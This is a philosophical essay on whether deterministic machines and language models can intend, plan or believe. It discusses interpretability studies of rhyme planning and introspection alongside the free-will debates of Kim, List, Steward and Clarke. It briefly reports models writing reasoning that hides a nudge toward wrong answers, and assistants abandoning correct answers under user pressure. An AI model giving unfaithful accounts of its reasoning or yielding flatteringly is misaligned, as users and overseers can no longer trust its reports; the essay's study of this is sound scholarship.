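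These groups define "planning" differently, so judging their disagreement by that word would be unfair to either side. In many models, a coming rhyme probably influences earlier words somewhat, but a separate target at the line break is much rarer. Maar and colleagues found signs of one in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, and Ma and Rui confirmed the Gemma 3 27B result, so the finding in Claude is not unique to one company's model. All of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and planning increased with size within the Qwen-3 family, so negative results in small models are weak evidence about larger ones.

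### Can a model tell what it meant to say?

Anscombe thought that people know what they are doing without having to watch themselves. Jack Lindsey, who also led the poetry study, tested something related in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025). He showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. A user can write part of an assistant's reply for it, so Lindsey filled in the reply himself with an unrelated word, such as "bread". He then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident.

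The model normally answered that the word was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the conversation, but added the activations for "bread" while the model was processing the original sentence, before the word appeared in its reply. This time the model claimed it had meant to say "bread" and made up an explanation of why the word had come to mind.

He ran the test on 50 pairs of sentences and words. Adding the matching concept reduced the share of replies that called the word an accident, and the reduction was significant at layers slightly past the middle of the network. He compared this with adding a random concept, to check that the disturbance alone was not responsible. Adding the matching concept later, during the question about the filled-in word, did not have a similar effect. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest reductions among the models he tested, and many others showed smaller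 ones.

So the model's answer to "Did you mean to say that?" depends partly on what was happening in the network before the word appeared. If the model had only reread the conversation, it would have given the same answer both times, because the text was the same. But the second answer was false, because Lindsey had chosen the word that the model said it had meant to say. People make similar mistakes. In a 2005 experiment led by the psychologist Petter Johansson, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Many didn't notice and explained why they had preferred that face.

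It's less clear that the earlier state is an intention. Lindsey describes it as a representation of the model's predicted output. Someone who hears "the cat sat on the" may expect "mat" without intending to say anything. Prediction and intention are harder to tell apart in a language model, because it produces its replies by predicting them. A sceptic can say that the model compared the word with its earlier prediction and found that they matched. That would still be a check on its own earlier state, but a rather simple one.

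In a separate test, Lindsey told the model that he might insert a "thought" into its activations and asked whether it noticed one. He counted a success only if the model reported the insertion before naming the concept and then named it correctly. Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, which is the paper's best-known success rate. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable". In 100 trials without an insertion, none of the released models he tested claimed to notice one. When he instead asked, without explaining the set-up, whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept.

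In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated this test on large open models. The models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they couldn't reliably identify it. Their wrong answers tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". This is a serious limitation for the question of intentions, because knowing that you intend to catch a train requires knowing what the intention is, not just that you have one.

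### Beliefs

The accounts of intention in the last section also require beliefs. In "Still No Lie Detector for Language Models" (2023), the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann examined whether language models have beliefs. They tested two kinds of probe that other researchers had designed to detect, from a model's activations, whether the model treats a statement as true.

Neither method generalized well. Probes trained to separate true statements from false ones did badly when the statements contained "not". If a probe detects what a model believes and can classify "Paris is in France" correctly, it should also be able to classify "Paris is not in France" correctly. The probes had presumably detected something that correlated with truth in the training examples.

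Levinstein and Herrmann left open the possibility that models have beliefs. They rejected the argument that a system trained only to predict text cannot have any, since keeping track of what is true may be a good way to predict what people write. Similarly, natural selection favoured survival and reproduction, yet it produced animals that keep track of the truth. In a later paper, "Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs" (2024), they proposed four conditions for calling an internal state a belief. It should be accurate, cohere with other such states, work in the same way across subjects, and play a part in what the model does. The poetry experiments test the last condition for plans, and a probe alone cannot show that a state meets it.

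### Is it only imitation?

Language models are trained on text in which many people say "I meant to do that", so they would say such things whether or not they had any intentions. Their answers are also inconsistent. In "Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that the assistants of that time often gave up correct answers when a user asked whether they were sure. Lindsey's results also depended heavily on his wording. We would doubt that a person had many plans if the plans they stated changed with the phrasing of every question.

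Imitation explains some of the models' reports about their own reasoning very well. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the method people learn in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues traced the actual calculation and found that the model had instead estimated the rough sum along one path through the network, worked out the last digit along another, and combined the two.

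Training affects the reports of inserted thoughts as well. None of the models Lindsey tested before assistant training could distinguish real insertions from false alarms. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues likewise conclude that assistant training largely brings out the ability. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), researchers trained a model with 7 billion weights to report inserted concepts, and it then named some that had not appeared in its training. Developers can therefore produce such reports on purpose, which makes the reports poor evidence of an inner life that training merely uncovered. The reports can still carry information, since a model that correctly names a new concept must be getting that information from somewhere.

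The poetry experiments are much harder to explain as imitation of how people describe their plans. Researchers didn't ask the model about its plans. When they suppressed its representation of "rabbit", it wrote a different line ending in another word, and having read many descriptions of people's plans would not cause that. The network presumably learned to prepare its rhymes from human verse, but people also learn this from other people's verse, and where a skill came from doesn't settle how it works now.

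Some unreliable explanations count as evidence of planning. Maar and colleagues cite experiments by Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023), who nudged models towards wrong answers. The models often wrote out reasoning that supported the wrong answer without mentioning the nudge. This reasoning was a false account of how the models reached the answer, but the answer seems to have shaped the steps that came before it, much as "rabbit" shaped "like a".

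### From a rhyme to a commitment

A rhyme that guides one line is much more limited than the traveller's intention to catch the noon train, which lasts for hours and persists despite a puncture and a lunch invitation. The rhyme experiments span about a dozen words and hardly test for such persistence. The closest they come to an obstacle is the Qwen-3 test, in which a model had to reach a new rhyme from a line written for the old one. The models often succeeded, but they only had to find one suitable last word, and the researchers were holding the new target in place.

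Chiappetta and Mahari propose looking for longer commitments in behaviour. Their measure of "functional intentionality" would include planning problems, multi-step jobs using different tools, and tests that interrupt the system to see whether it returns to its plan. As an example, they score an imaginary assistant that drafts and revises contracts at about 3.0 out of 4, the second-highest level. They have not scored a real system, and they warn that a system might imitate purposeful behaviour during a test without keeping it up in use.

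Even a well-validated score would measure only behaviour, and Block's lookup machine could produce the same behaviour. The poetry experiments examine the network's internal workings, but only on a very small task.

A better experiment would give an AI agent a job lasting several hours, block its first approach, offer it a conflicting job, and look for an internal state that keeps it working on the original one. If removing that state made the agent stop looking for other approaches and accept the conflicting job, the state would do most of what Bratman says an intention does. None of these studies has tried this. The experiment would work just as well on a deterministic agent that always chose the most probable token.

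## If the circuits settle every step, what is left for an intention to do?

Premise 2 of the determinism argument holds that software does nothing that its circuits do not do. This premise might seem to establish the conclusion by itself. If so, the argument does not need premise 3, which says that intending requires an ability to respond differently in the same situation. When the delivery robot turns into the south corridor, its transistors and motors account for the whole movement, so an intention in its memory seems to have nothing left to do, and a state that never does anything is hardly an intention.

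### Malcolm's man on the ladder

Malcolm (1968), in *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, made this kind of argument about people. He imagined a complete theory of the nervous system that could explain and predict every bodily movement not caused by an outside force. The theory would include nerve impulses and muscle contractions, but no desires or intentions.

A man climbs a ladder because the wind has blown his hat onto the roof and he wants it back. A neurological theory explains the same climb by the state of his nerves. Malcolm argued that if that state was enough to produce every movement, the man would have climbed in the same way even if he had not intended to fetch his hat. But a cause is supposed to make a difference, so if the climb would have happened anyway, the intention did not cause it.

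Malcolm also thought that effects on behaviour are part of what "intend" means. If the man has a ladder, no fear of heights and no other reason to hold back, yet stays on the ground, he did not really intend to fetch the hat. So if intentions never affected what anyone did, nobody would have any. Asserting something is an intentional act, so if the theory were true of everyone, nobody could assert that it was. Malcolm concluded that nobody could consistently claim the theory was true, but he did not think this proved it false.

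He compared the theory with a hidden motor. A man turns a doorknob and the door opens, but he did not open it, because a concealed electric motor unconnected to the knob did. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the motor would have run even if nobody had touched the knob. The nervous state that moves the climber's legs may not be separate from his intention in that way.

Alvin Goldman attacked the argument at this point in "The Compatibility of Mechanism and Purpose" (1969). He agreed that an intention causes behaviour only if the behaviour would not have happened without it, setting aside cases with a second, independent cause. But he denied that a sufficient nervous state makes the intention unnecessary. Holding a winning lottery ticket is enough to collect the prize, but it doesn't follow that the winner could have collected it without a ticket. Similarly, if the man could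 not have been in that nervous state without intending to fetch his hat, without the intention he would have been in some other state and might have stayed on the ground.

The robot stores "room 12" as a pattern of voltages, and those voltages are part of the physical state that produces its movements. Without the goal, that state would have been different.

Malcolm had considered and rejected several ways of tying an intention to a nervous state. He thought it meaningless to identify the two, since nobody could discover that an intention was located in the brain. He also rejected the idea that the nervous state causes the movement and the intention as separate effects. In that case, he objected, the state that makes people climb ladders could always have caused an intention not to climb, and everyone would then constantly do what they intended not to do.

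These objections are weaker when applied to a program. An engineer can say which memory cells hold the goal. On the functional view, the contents of those cells count as the goal of reaching room 12 only because of how the rest of the program uses them. If storing "12" always sent the robot away from room 12, the stored "12" would not be the goal of going there.

In a postscript, Malcolm admitted he was not entirely convinced by his own argument. He did not believe he had proved that the two kinds of explanation exclude each other, and he hoped his paper would provoke a convincing argument that they are compatible.

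In *Mechanism and Responsibility*, Dennett (1973) used his intentional stance to argue that a mechanistic explanation of behavior doesn't rule out an intentional one. If an opponent explains a chess computer's move by saying it was protecting its queen, an engineer's explanation from the circuits doesn't make that false, or less useful for predicting the next move. But someone could accept this and still ask whether the goal of protecting the queen *causes* anything, or is only a convenient way of talking.

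### Kim's exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim gave the best-known version of this question, most fully in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998). His exclusion argument assumes that mental states depend on physical states but are not identical to them, and that every physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause. It also assumes that an event doesn't have two separate sufficient causes at once, except in unusual cases such as two members of a firing squad hitting the heart at the same instant.

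Suppose a traveller's intention to catch the noon train seems to make her legs move. Events in her brain and nerves are already sufficient to cause the movement. If her intention is something separate from those events, it can be a cause only if the movement has two sufficient causes, like a death by firing squad in which either of two shots would have killed. It would be strange if every human action were like that, so an intention separate from those events causes nothing.

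Goldman's reply doesn't answer this argument, because Kim allowed that the intention and the brain state always go together. Suppose the robot has a lamp that lights whenever it has a delivery to make. If the lamp had been dark, the robot would have had no delivery to make and would have stayed where it was, but the lamp doesn't drive the motors. If Kim's argument is right, an intention may likewise accompany an action without causing it.

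The exclusion argument does not depend on determinism. If a transistor sometimes switched by chance, its physical state would fix the odds, and nothing else would determine whether it switched. An intention would have no more to do than in a deterministic computer.

Kim thought that intentions do have effects. He took the argument to show that mental states would have none if they were something over and above physical states. In *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005), he held that states such as beliefs and intentions can be defined by their causal roles, though he doubted that the way experiences feel could be. A brain state that plays the role of a person's intention is then that intention, so the intention has all the brain state's effects. Likewise, if a program's memory cells play the whole role of an intention, the intention has all the cells' effects. Denying that playing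 the role is enough may be a good objection to machine intentions, but it is a different objection from Kim's.

### When a goal makes a difference

The philosopher Christian List prefers to reject Kim's assumption about competing causes. He and Peter Menzies argued in 2009 that it is not generally true if a cause is something that makes a difference to its effect. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List applies the same idea to machines. On his account, a mental state is a difference-making cause of an action only if it passes two tests:

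1. Take the mental state away, and the person would no longer act in that way.
2. Keep the mental state but vary the circumstances a little, and the person would still act in that way.

List's intention to vote "yes" in a committee passes both tests for being a cause of his raising his arm. He would keep his arm down if he didn't have the intention, and as long as he had it, he would raise his arm even in a slightly warmer room or a different chair.

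The robot's stored goal also passes. If an engineer replaced "room 12" with "room 30" and changed nothing else, the robot would go to room 30. If she left the goal alone but the battery was a little lower, or a ladder blocked one corridor, the robot would still go to room 12. If she changed the lamp directly by unscrewing the bulb, the robot would keep driving, so the lamp fails the first test.

The robot's exact physical state, down to every voltage, has more difficulty passing this test. That state was enough to send the robot to room 12. But if one wire had carried 0.11 volts instead of 0.10, the state would have been different and the robot would still have gone there. The exact state contains too much detail to be what made the difference. Stephen Yablo gave a similar example in 1992, of a pigeon that is trained to peck at anything red and pecks at a scarlet patch. The scarlet color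 was enough to make it peck, but it would have pecked at a crimson patch too, so the patch's being red made the difference.

List quotes the philosopher John Campbell's claim that human actions have no "control variables" at the physical level, meaning quantities that systematically change what someone does when they are changed. This is less plausible for a simple robot. Its engineer can point to the few memory cells that hold the number 12 and change their voltages. This works just as well as changing the goal, because it is the same change. So the goal can be a cause of what the robot does without ruling out the physical cause.

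In the experiments on rhyming verse, researchers tested something like List's first condition by suppressing a language model's "rabbit" features. They came closer to testing the second condition by inserting a planned word into a range of poems, which usually worked. Neither test needs randomness. A noise source that sometimes made the robot abandon its parcel would only make the second condition hold less reliably.

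### Programs that direct electrons

Two physicists, George Ellis and Barbara Drossel, defend the causal power of software in stronger terms. Ellis and Drossel (2019), in *How Downwards Causation Occurs in Digital Computers*, argue that programs control which transistors conduct and when. In the type they describe, current flows if the voltage on the transistor's gate exceeds a threshold:

$$V(t) > V_{\text{threshold}}.$$

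A running program determines how the voltage $V(t)$ changes at each transistor. If someone replaces a chess program with one that calculates the airflow over a wing, different currents flow through the same chip. Those who say that the program causes the currents mean that changing the program changes the currents in this way.

One of their examples is bubble sort, a method that goes through a list, swaps neighbouring items that are in the wrong order, and repeats until the list is sorted. Programmers can write it in many languages and run it on many kinds of chip. The currents differ, but the list always ends up in order. If a programmer reverses the comparison between neighbours, the list comes out backwards. As with the red patch, the order of the list depends on the method, not on the exact currents that carry it out.

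Ellis and Drossel go further and claim that physics is not causally complete. The laws of physics don't specify which program someone will load, or how much a bank will let a customer withdraw. In *Quantum physics, digital computers, and life from a holistic perspective*, Ellis (2024) makes the same claim about living things and describes human thinking as symbol processing too.

An anonymous referee of the 2019 paper objected that physical events accompany every such input. The bank's computer, for instance, holds the customer's limit in physical memory. Ellis and Drossel agreed, but replied that the logic drives the physical events, since changing the algorithm changes the currents. That reply supports their claim that algorithms make a difference, but it doesn't show a gap in the physical causes, because nobody can change a program without changing something physical. The voltage on one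 transistor's gate comes from outside that transistor, but usually from other transistors on the same chip.

They also accept that once a program and all its data are in memory, every later outcome is fixed. So a program can direct electrons even though it could not have directed them differently from the same starting state. This answers someone who thinks that software has no causal role, but premise 3 requires more.

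### Explaining a machine as an agent

The tests for difference-making are only part of List's account of free will, which sets three necessary conditions. The system must have intentional agency, which means that it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. It must have alternative possibilities, or different actions it could take. And it must have causal control, so that its intentional states are the difference-making causes of what it does. Unlike a sleepwalker, a competent adult who signs a contract normally meets all three conditions.

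List decides whether a machine meets them by asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to see it that way. This resembles Dennett's intentional stance, but List thinks Dennett makes agency depend too much on the interpreter. For List, a successful explanation is evidence of agency, not what agency consists in, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. So if a machine seemed to be pursuing a goal but turned out to be looking up its replies in Block's table, he could say the evidence had been misleading.

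People who investigate AI systems already use explanations of this kind. In an investigation published in August 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, described what seemed to motivate a group of AI agents.

List ascribes free will to the whole system that the hardware and software produce, not to the computer as a physical device, just as he says a person has free will but her brain does not. This somewhat weakens premise 2. The robot's processor carries out every step of the delivery, but it doesn't follow that the processor intends to deliver a parcel or that the robot lacks that intention.

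List is stricter about alternatives than many compatibilists. He argues that an intentional explanation assumes the agent has several options, evaluates them against its goals and chooses one. To explain why a self-driving car failed to stop at a junction, we say why it drove on *rather than* stopping. In List's view, even Martin Luther, who supposedly said he could do no other, had a choice. Luther could have renounced his criticism of the Church, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do.

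So List accepts something close to premise 3. He therefore has to explain how a machine with deterministic circuits can have more than one option.

### Can one machine have one next step and two?

His explanation is that a system can be deterministic at one level of description and indeterministic at another. Suppose that at the most detailed level a machine can be in state $a$, which always leads to $c$, or state $b$, which always leads to $d$. In a coarser description of the same machine, $a$ and $b$ both count as "deliberating".

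| Detailed state now | Detailed state next | Coarse state now | Coarse state next |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $c$ | Deliberating | Accepting the job |
| $b$ | $d$ | Deliberating | Refusing the job |

Every detailed state has exactly one successor, but "deliberating" has two. If $\delta$ gives the next detailed state and $m$ translates a detailed state into a coarse one, the possible next steps are

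$$\{\,m(\delta(s)) : m(s) = \text{deliberating}\,\} = \{\text{accepting}, \text{refusing}\}.$$

Determinism would carry over to the coarse description only if all the detailed states within each coarse state led to the same next coarse state, and there is no general reason why they should. List proposes that we judge an agent's options at the level where we describe it as an agent, so what its circuits do doesn't matter to that judgment.

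If List is right, the determinism argument fails because "indistinguishable" changes meaning between premises. In premise 1, indistinguishable situations match in every stored bit, while in List's version of premise 3 they need only match in the terms we use to describe agents. A machine could always respond the same way when every bit matches and still respond differently in situations that match only in those terms.

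An obvious objection is that the two options exist only because the coarse description leaves out the machine's exact state, which determines what it will do. A machine in state $a$ is going to accept the job. Even Turing's wheel has this kind of openness, though nobody thinks it has a choice. If we describe the wheel only by its lamp, then with the lever released, "off" can lead to either "off" or "on".

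Several philosophers have criticized List's earlier statements of the view. In "Supervenient Freedom and the Free Will Deadlock" (2017), Nadine Elzein and Tuomas Pernu argued that openness at the level of agents doesn't resolve the old dispute over whether free will is compatible with determinism. In "Free Will as a Higher-Level Phenomenon?" (2020), Alexander Gebharter used a simple probabilistic model to argue that determinism at the physical level does rule out doing otherwise at the level of the agent. In the example above, the chance of refusing might be one half given only that the machine is deliberating, but given that it is in state $a$,

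$$P(\text{refusing} \mid a) = 0.$$

List replies that the two options don't depend on what anyone knows, since a person who knew that the machine was in state $a$ would still agree that "deliberating" has two possible successors. He also thinks that we should use our best explanations to judge which facts about agents are real. If we can't explain a system well without saying that it chooses between options, we have good reason to believe that it does. We have no such reason to believe that the wheel chooses, because anyone can explain a wheel with three positions without mentioning choice.

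The first part of the answer is correct, but a defender of premise 3 can insist that the difference between $a$ and $b$ has to be held fixed. The second part relies entirely on explanation, and our best explanation of a machine may allow it only one option. At 2:42 the delivery robot had a parcel to deliver and knew how long each trip would take. Those goals and beliefs, together with its rules, already settled that it would reject the toner order. So even the description of the robot as an agent allows only one next step. A second would appear only in special cases, such as when a pseudo-random number decides between two equally good routes, and it would be strange if the robot had intentions only in those cases.

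List might reply that reasons don't remove options. He always orders a non-alcoholic drink in restaurants, and he says his friends can predict this even though he could choose otherwise. But if the robot "could" have accepted the toner in the same sense, this may mean only that it considered accepting, found that option worse, and would have accepted if its reasons had been different. That is close to McCarthy's weak sense of having alternatives, which can apply to a deterministic machine without any coarse description.

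### Chess computers, thermostats and Minecraft

List thinks we should treat something as making choices only if this explains its behavior clearly better than the alternatives do, so ranking options is not enough for free will. A chess computer that considers the legal moves and picks the one with the highest score can be described as a simple agent making choices. List argues that we could describe it equally well, without mentioning choice, as a system whose states are board positions, with a fixed rule that assigns one next position to each. Similarly, a mechanical description of a thermostat is simpler than saying that it "believes" the room is cold and "wants" to warm it.

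This works well for the thermostat, whose behaviour fits into a single sentence, but the chess computer is a harder case. Chess has about $10^{44}$ possible positions by one common estimate, so nobody could write out the rule position by position. The only practical way to state the rule is that the computer moves to whichever position scores best, which again describes the computer as having a goal. List admits in a footnote that someone might argue this. Since he also allows agency to be rich or narrow, it would be reasonable to treat the chess computer as a narrow agent.

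Another difficulty with the test is that its result could change without any change in the machine. List says that we may be justified in ascribing choice to a machine if it is too complex for anyone to explain in practice without mentioning goals. But researchers might later develop better tools and explain the same machine from its internal workings. Because List treats explanation only as evidence, he can say that the researchers have learned something new about the machine. Their explanation might even support the original ascription by revealing an internal state that stands for the goal and guides the machine towards it.

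In *Artificial intelligence and free will*, Martela (2025) applies the same three conditions to agents that combine a language model with memory, planning and a means of acting. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he drew on Dennett and List and examined two agents. One was Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft by setting itself tasks, writing code to carry them out and keeping the code that works. The other was Spitenik, a fictional drone. Martela concluded that both have "functional free will", which he distinguishes from "physical free will". The Debrief quotes him as saying that we need to assume free will in the latest AI agents to understand and predict them.

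That last claim seems too strong. If Voyager collects iron before making an iron pickaxe, we can explain this by saying that it wants the pickaxe and has worked out what it needs. This explanation assumes a goal and some information, but List and his critics disagree about whether it also assumes free will. Martela's examples also can't show which internal states produce the behaviour, and one of the two agents doesn't exist. However, Voyager would be a good subject for List's first test because it stores its current task as text. Researchers could replace that text and see whether Voyager pursued the new task.

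List thinks Martela's label is misleading, because "functional" free will sounds like a lesser version of the real thing. He thinks there is only one kind of free will, which belongs to the level of agents. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that List's own framework is ambiguous, because it does not properly separate functional autonomy from something more demanding. The paper relies partly on Robert Kane's work on whether an agent is the true origin of its choices. This dispute is about what counts as free will. The heavy smoker intends to light her cigarette even if she could not have resisted, so a machine might lack free will and still intend to deliver a parcel.

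## Does intending require an open future?

The heavy smoker shows that a threat to free will need not threaten intention. But Helen Steward (2012), in *The Metaphysical Presuppositions of Moral Responsibility*, argues that determinism rules out action itself, in cats as much as in people, a view she calls agency incompatibilism. If she is right, and if only things that can act have intentions, then there is a serious argument for premise 3. List's coarse descriptions would not satisfy her, because she requires the world itself to have more than one possible future.

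### Acting as settling

On accounts like Davidson's, an action is a movement that the person's mental states cause in the right way, which could happen in a deterministic world. Steward objects that such accounts leave out the agent. She says that even a firm intention doesn't get anyone moving by itself, because the person still has to act on it. Someone can have every reason to get up, resolve to do it, and still stay in bed. Steward thinks we find this easy to understand because we credit agents with a two-way power, the power to do a thing or not to do it. An agent uses that power to settle what her body will do at that moment.

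Clarke, in *Agency and Incompatibilism*, reconstructs the argument from Steward's book *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012). In outline, it runs:

1. Whenever an agent acts, something is up to the agent.
2. If something is up to the agent at that time, the agent settles it then.
3. Nobody can settle what something earlier has already settled.
4. If determinism is true, the distant past and the laws of nature have already settled everything.
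5. So if determinism is true, nobody ever acts.

Clarke also suggests what "settle" would have to mean. Let $L$ be the laws of nature and $p$ a claim such as "the traveller's left foot moves at noon", and read $\Rightarrow$ as "guarantees". An action $a$ settles whether $p$ is true if

$$a \wedge L \Rightarrow p \qquad \text{or} \qquad a \wedge L \Rightarrow \neg p,$$

and if nothing that existed earlier, together with $L$, guarantees either answer. In a deterministic world, the state of things a million years ago guarantees an answer to every such question about today. No action today can then settle anything.

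### Why cats count

Steward thinks it is a mistake to start an account of free will from what separates people from other animals, as most writers do. She cites research in developmental psychology suggesting that infants as young as three months treat some of the things around them as moving themselves. As children grow, she argues, they come to think of people and many animals as having a point of view, wanting things and controlling their own bodies. She also thinks it would be suspicious if human beings were the only large objects to escape determinism. On her view, the power that matters for free will evolved long before anyone could reason about right and wrong. Clarke reports that Steward, in her book, counts cows, spiders and perhaps earthworms as agents.

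Steward accepts that instinct may leave a bored cat unable to stop itself from stalking a mouse it spots. The stalking can still be an action, because the cat can vary its route, how long it pauses and where it crouches. An action needs only some description under which the agent could have refrained from it. A heroin addict who is bound to inject may still use either arm, and a parent who can't help running into a burning house to save her children may go in by the front door or the back. The smoker, likewise, could have held the lighter in her other hand.

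These concessions matter for premise 3 because they imply that, even on Steward's view, what someone intends need not be open. The past might already guarantee that the cat will go after the mouse and that the parent will try to save her children. The openness Steward requires can lie entirely in how the body carries out the intention.

### What follows for a deterministic machine

The delivery robot has no such openness. Steward's argument is about determinism in the world at large, but the robot would lack this openness even in a world where people's orders really could have been different. Its stored state and latest sensor signals fix what its wheels do next, down to which side of the corridor it takes. If anything settled that the robot would turn south, it was whatever put the ladder in its way. By Steward's standard, a deterministic machine does not act, because it carries out what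 its past and surroundings have settled.

Much of Steward's case against machine agency would survive if engineers built computers that were not deterministic. Clarke notes that, on Steward's account, an undetermined event such as an unstable atom emitting a particle can also settle matters, so settling alone doesn't make something an agent. Random steering would therefore not be enough to make a robot an agent in her view. Steward writes that no clock, computer or phone "has" a body in the sense that an animal does. When a computer opens a program, some of its parts change others, and she sees nothing left for the computer as a whole to do. She also says that all the agents we know of are animals, and she doubts that we have a coherent idea of any other kind.

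### Two senses of "settle"

Clarke objects that "settle" has ordinary uses that are compatible with determinism. Suppose he wants to know whether Oswald acted alone in killing Kennedy. He reads, talks to people who know the subject, and makes up his mind, and at that moment he settles what he believes. The state of the world long ago may have guaranteed that he would come to believe it, but he had not made up his mind until then. Clarke sees no contradiction in saying that the past settled the matter by guaranteeing it and that he settled it by deciding.

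Clarke makes the same point about "up to you". He and his wife have agreed that the route is up to her when they go for a walk. If a graduate student asks whether she may arrange her studies in a certain way, and no rule forbids it, he tells her it's up to her. Neither use of the phrase seems to commit anyone to a view about physics.

Steward (2014), in *Replies to Randolph Clarke, John Bishop and Helen Beebee*, conceded two points. She had tried to distinguish her stronger sense of "settle" by speaking of settling a matter *at a time*, but she agreed that this fails because Clarke settles his belief at a time too. She also agreed that she had been too quick to assume that her opponents all rely on an account like Davidson's. She did not concede the central point, replying that it is an empirical question which sense of "settle" belongs to our concept of an agent. She pointed to evidence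 from developmental psychology and common intuitions in a later chapter of her book, but did not claim that it was conclusive.

Even if she is right about the concept, premise 3 needs more support. People may ordinarily think of a solid table as completely filled with matter. When physicists found that atoms are mostly empty space, people did not conclude that solid tables do not exist. A concept can include a false belief about the things it applies to, and the belief that agents face an open future might be such a belief.

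Steward's own position comes close to allowing this. In her 2012 paper she grants that physicists might one day show determinism to be true, and says that if they did so beyond dispute, she would have to withdraw the claim that agency is essentially indeterministic. She does not say she would conclude that nobody had ever acted. If such a discovery could lead us to drop that claim and still regard people as agents, then finding that a machine is deterministic can't be enough to show that it doesn't act.

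### Does a whole need gaps among its parts?

Steward also has to explain how an animal can move its own parts when its neurons and muscles seem able to account for every movement. To type a paragraph, she has to keep her balance, focus on the screen, draw on her knowledge of English and bring eight fingers to the right keys in the right order. Earlier states of her brain might be enough to produce each of these, but she argues that their coming together would still look like a vast coincidence unless we explain it by what the whole animal is doing. She calls the influence of a whole on its parts top-down causation.

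Beebee (2014), in *Radical indeterminism and top-down causation*, asked why this should require any indeterminism. Steward accepts that a car can demolish a wall even if facts about the impact were enough to bring the wall down, because the car's role does not exclude theirs. Beebee saw no reason to treat an agent and her neurons differently. She also found no separate argument for indeterminism in the point about coincidence. The delivery robot supports her view, since a deterministic control program coordinates its wheels, brakes and sensors.

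In reply, Steward agreed that some kinds of top-down causation might occur in a deterministic world. Her examples of wheels and whirlpools were meant to show only that wholes can influence their parts. But she said that agency requires indeterminism, because an agent must settle what happens as well as cause it. She added that facts about an agent can make a difference to what the agent does without this being enough for agency, since a stone's mass makes a difference to whether it breaks a window, and a stone is not an agent.

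That reply also applies to List's tests from the last section. The robot's stored goal can be a difference-making cause of its route without making the robot an agent in Steward's sense. But the reply depends entirely on settling, and she had just conceded that the word has a sense compatible with determinism.

Steward added that Beebee had shown her that her main commitment was to indeterminism itself. She thinks there are reasons to doubt universal determinism that have nothing to do with agents. In *Free Will*, an interview with Stephen Law (Steward and Law 2023), she says that physical laws constrain what she does but may not dictate it. She argues that we can predict planets but shouldn't generalize from them to everything else. If someone lets go of a $100 bill in St Mark's Square, nobody can say where it will land. She calls cases like the planets "little oases of predictability".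 Engineers design digital chips to be predictable, so her reasons for thinking that animals have open futures don't carry over to computers. Whether a computer's lack of an open future matters depends on the argument about settling.

### The program that could have castled

Many compatibilists agree that an agent needs alternatives but deny that determinism takes them away. Boylston Chess Club (2005), a chess blog, quotes the computer scientist David McAllester on a simple version of this view, close to McCarthy's. He says that a chess program's move is determined, but until the program finishes calculating, it "could" advance a pawn in the sense that the move is legal.

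Christopher Taylor and Daniel Dennett developed a stronger sense in "Who's Afraid of Determinism?" (2002). They imagined two deterministic chess programs playing each other repeatedly on one computer. Pseudo-random numbers make the games differ, but the whole series would repeat exactly if someone restarted the computer from the same state. They described computers as "marvels of determinism", a phrase quoted in Information Philosopher's critique, *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?*

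To see how one program could have castled in such a world, suppose both programs pass up a chance to castle and go on to lose. Program A had castling on its list and scored it just behind a pawn move. With a different pseudo-random number, or a moment longer to search, it would have castled. Program B's author forgot to include castling, so no small change in the situation would have led it to castle.

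| What "could have castled" means | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Castling was legal | Yes | Yes |
| It castles in some very similar situations | Yes | No |
| It might castle in exactly the same state | No | No |

Only the middle row shows the difference between the programs. The difference is real, since A's programmer might adjust its scoring, while B's has to add a missing rule. Neither programmer would learn anything new by rerunning the game from exactly the same state. Taylor and Dennett argued that when we ask what someone could have done, we usually want to know what happens when circumstances vary a little.

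The philosopher J. L. Austin had insisted on the bottom row. In "Ifs and Cans" (1956), he described missing a short putt and said that he could have holed it in conditions precisely as they were. But nobody can take the same putt twice, so golfers find out whether they can hole such putts by trying many similar ones. Their successes are evidence for the middle row, but not evidence that the ball might have gone in under exactly the same conditions.

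An incompatibilist can answer that this does not address the traditional problem of free will. Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, makes that objection to views like List's. Knowles, in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, presents the opposing case that what counts as possible depends on context, so the kind of possibility that determinism rules out may not be the kind that free will needs.

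Intention requires what the middle row describes, whichever of them is right about free will. The traveller's readiness to take the bus if her bicycle has a puncture concerns what she would do in slightly different circumstances, and she can have it in a deterministic world.

### Free will or plain intending?

Most of the debate about determinism concerns free will and moral responsibility rather than intending. According to the entry on free will in OECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science, the dominant questions are whether manipulated agents differ from causally determined ones and whether moral responsibility requires alternatives. Anyone who uses arguments from this debate to support premise 3 has to show that they also apply to intending.

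Examples that Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969 suggest that some actions don't require an open future. In the version Steward discusses, Gunnar plans to shoot Ridley. Cosser, a surgeon who also wants Ridley dead, has put a device in Gunnar's brain that will give him an irresistible desire to shoot if he wavers. Gunnar never wavers, so the device does nothing. Most people judge him responsible for the shooting even though he could not have avoided it.

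The example is easy to adapt to intentions. Suppose the device would have given Gunnar an intention to shoot just before he could lose his own. He could not then have lacked the intention, but the one he has is as ordinary as anyone's. Steward answers the original example by denying that a shooting caused by the device would have been Gunnar's own action. That reply is less convincing for an intention, because an intention is a state he would be in rather than something he would do.

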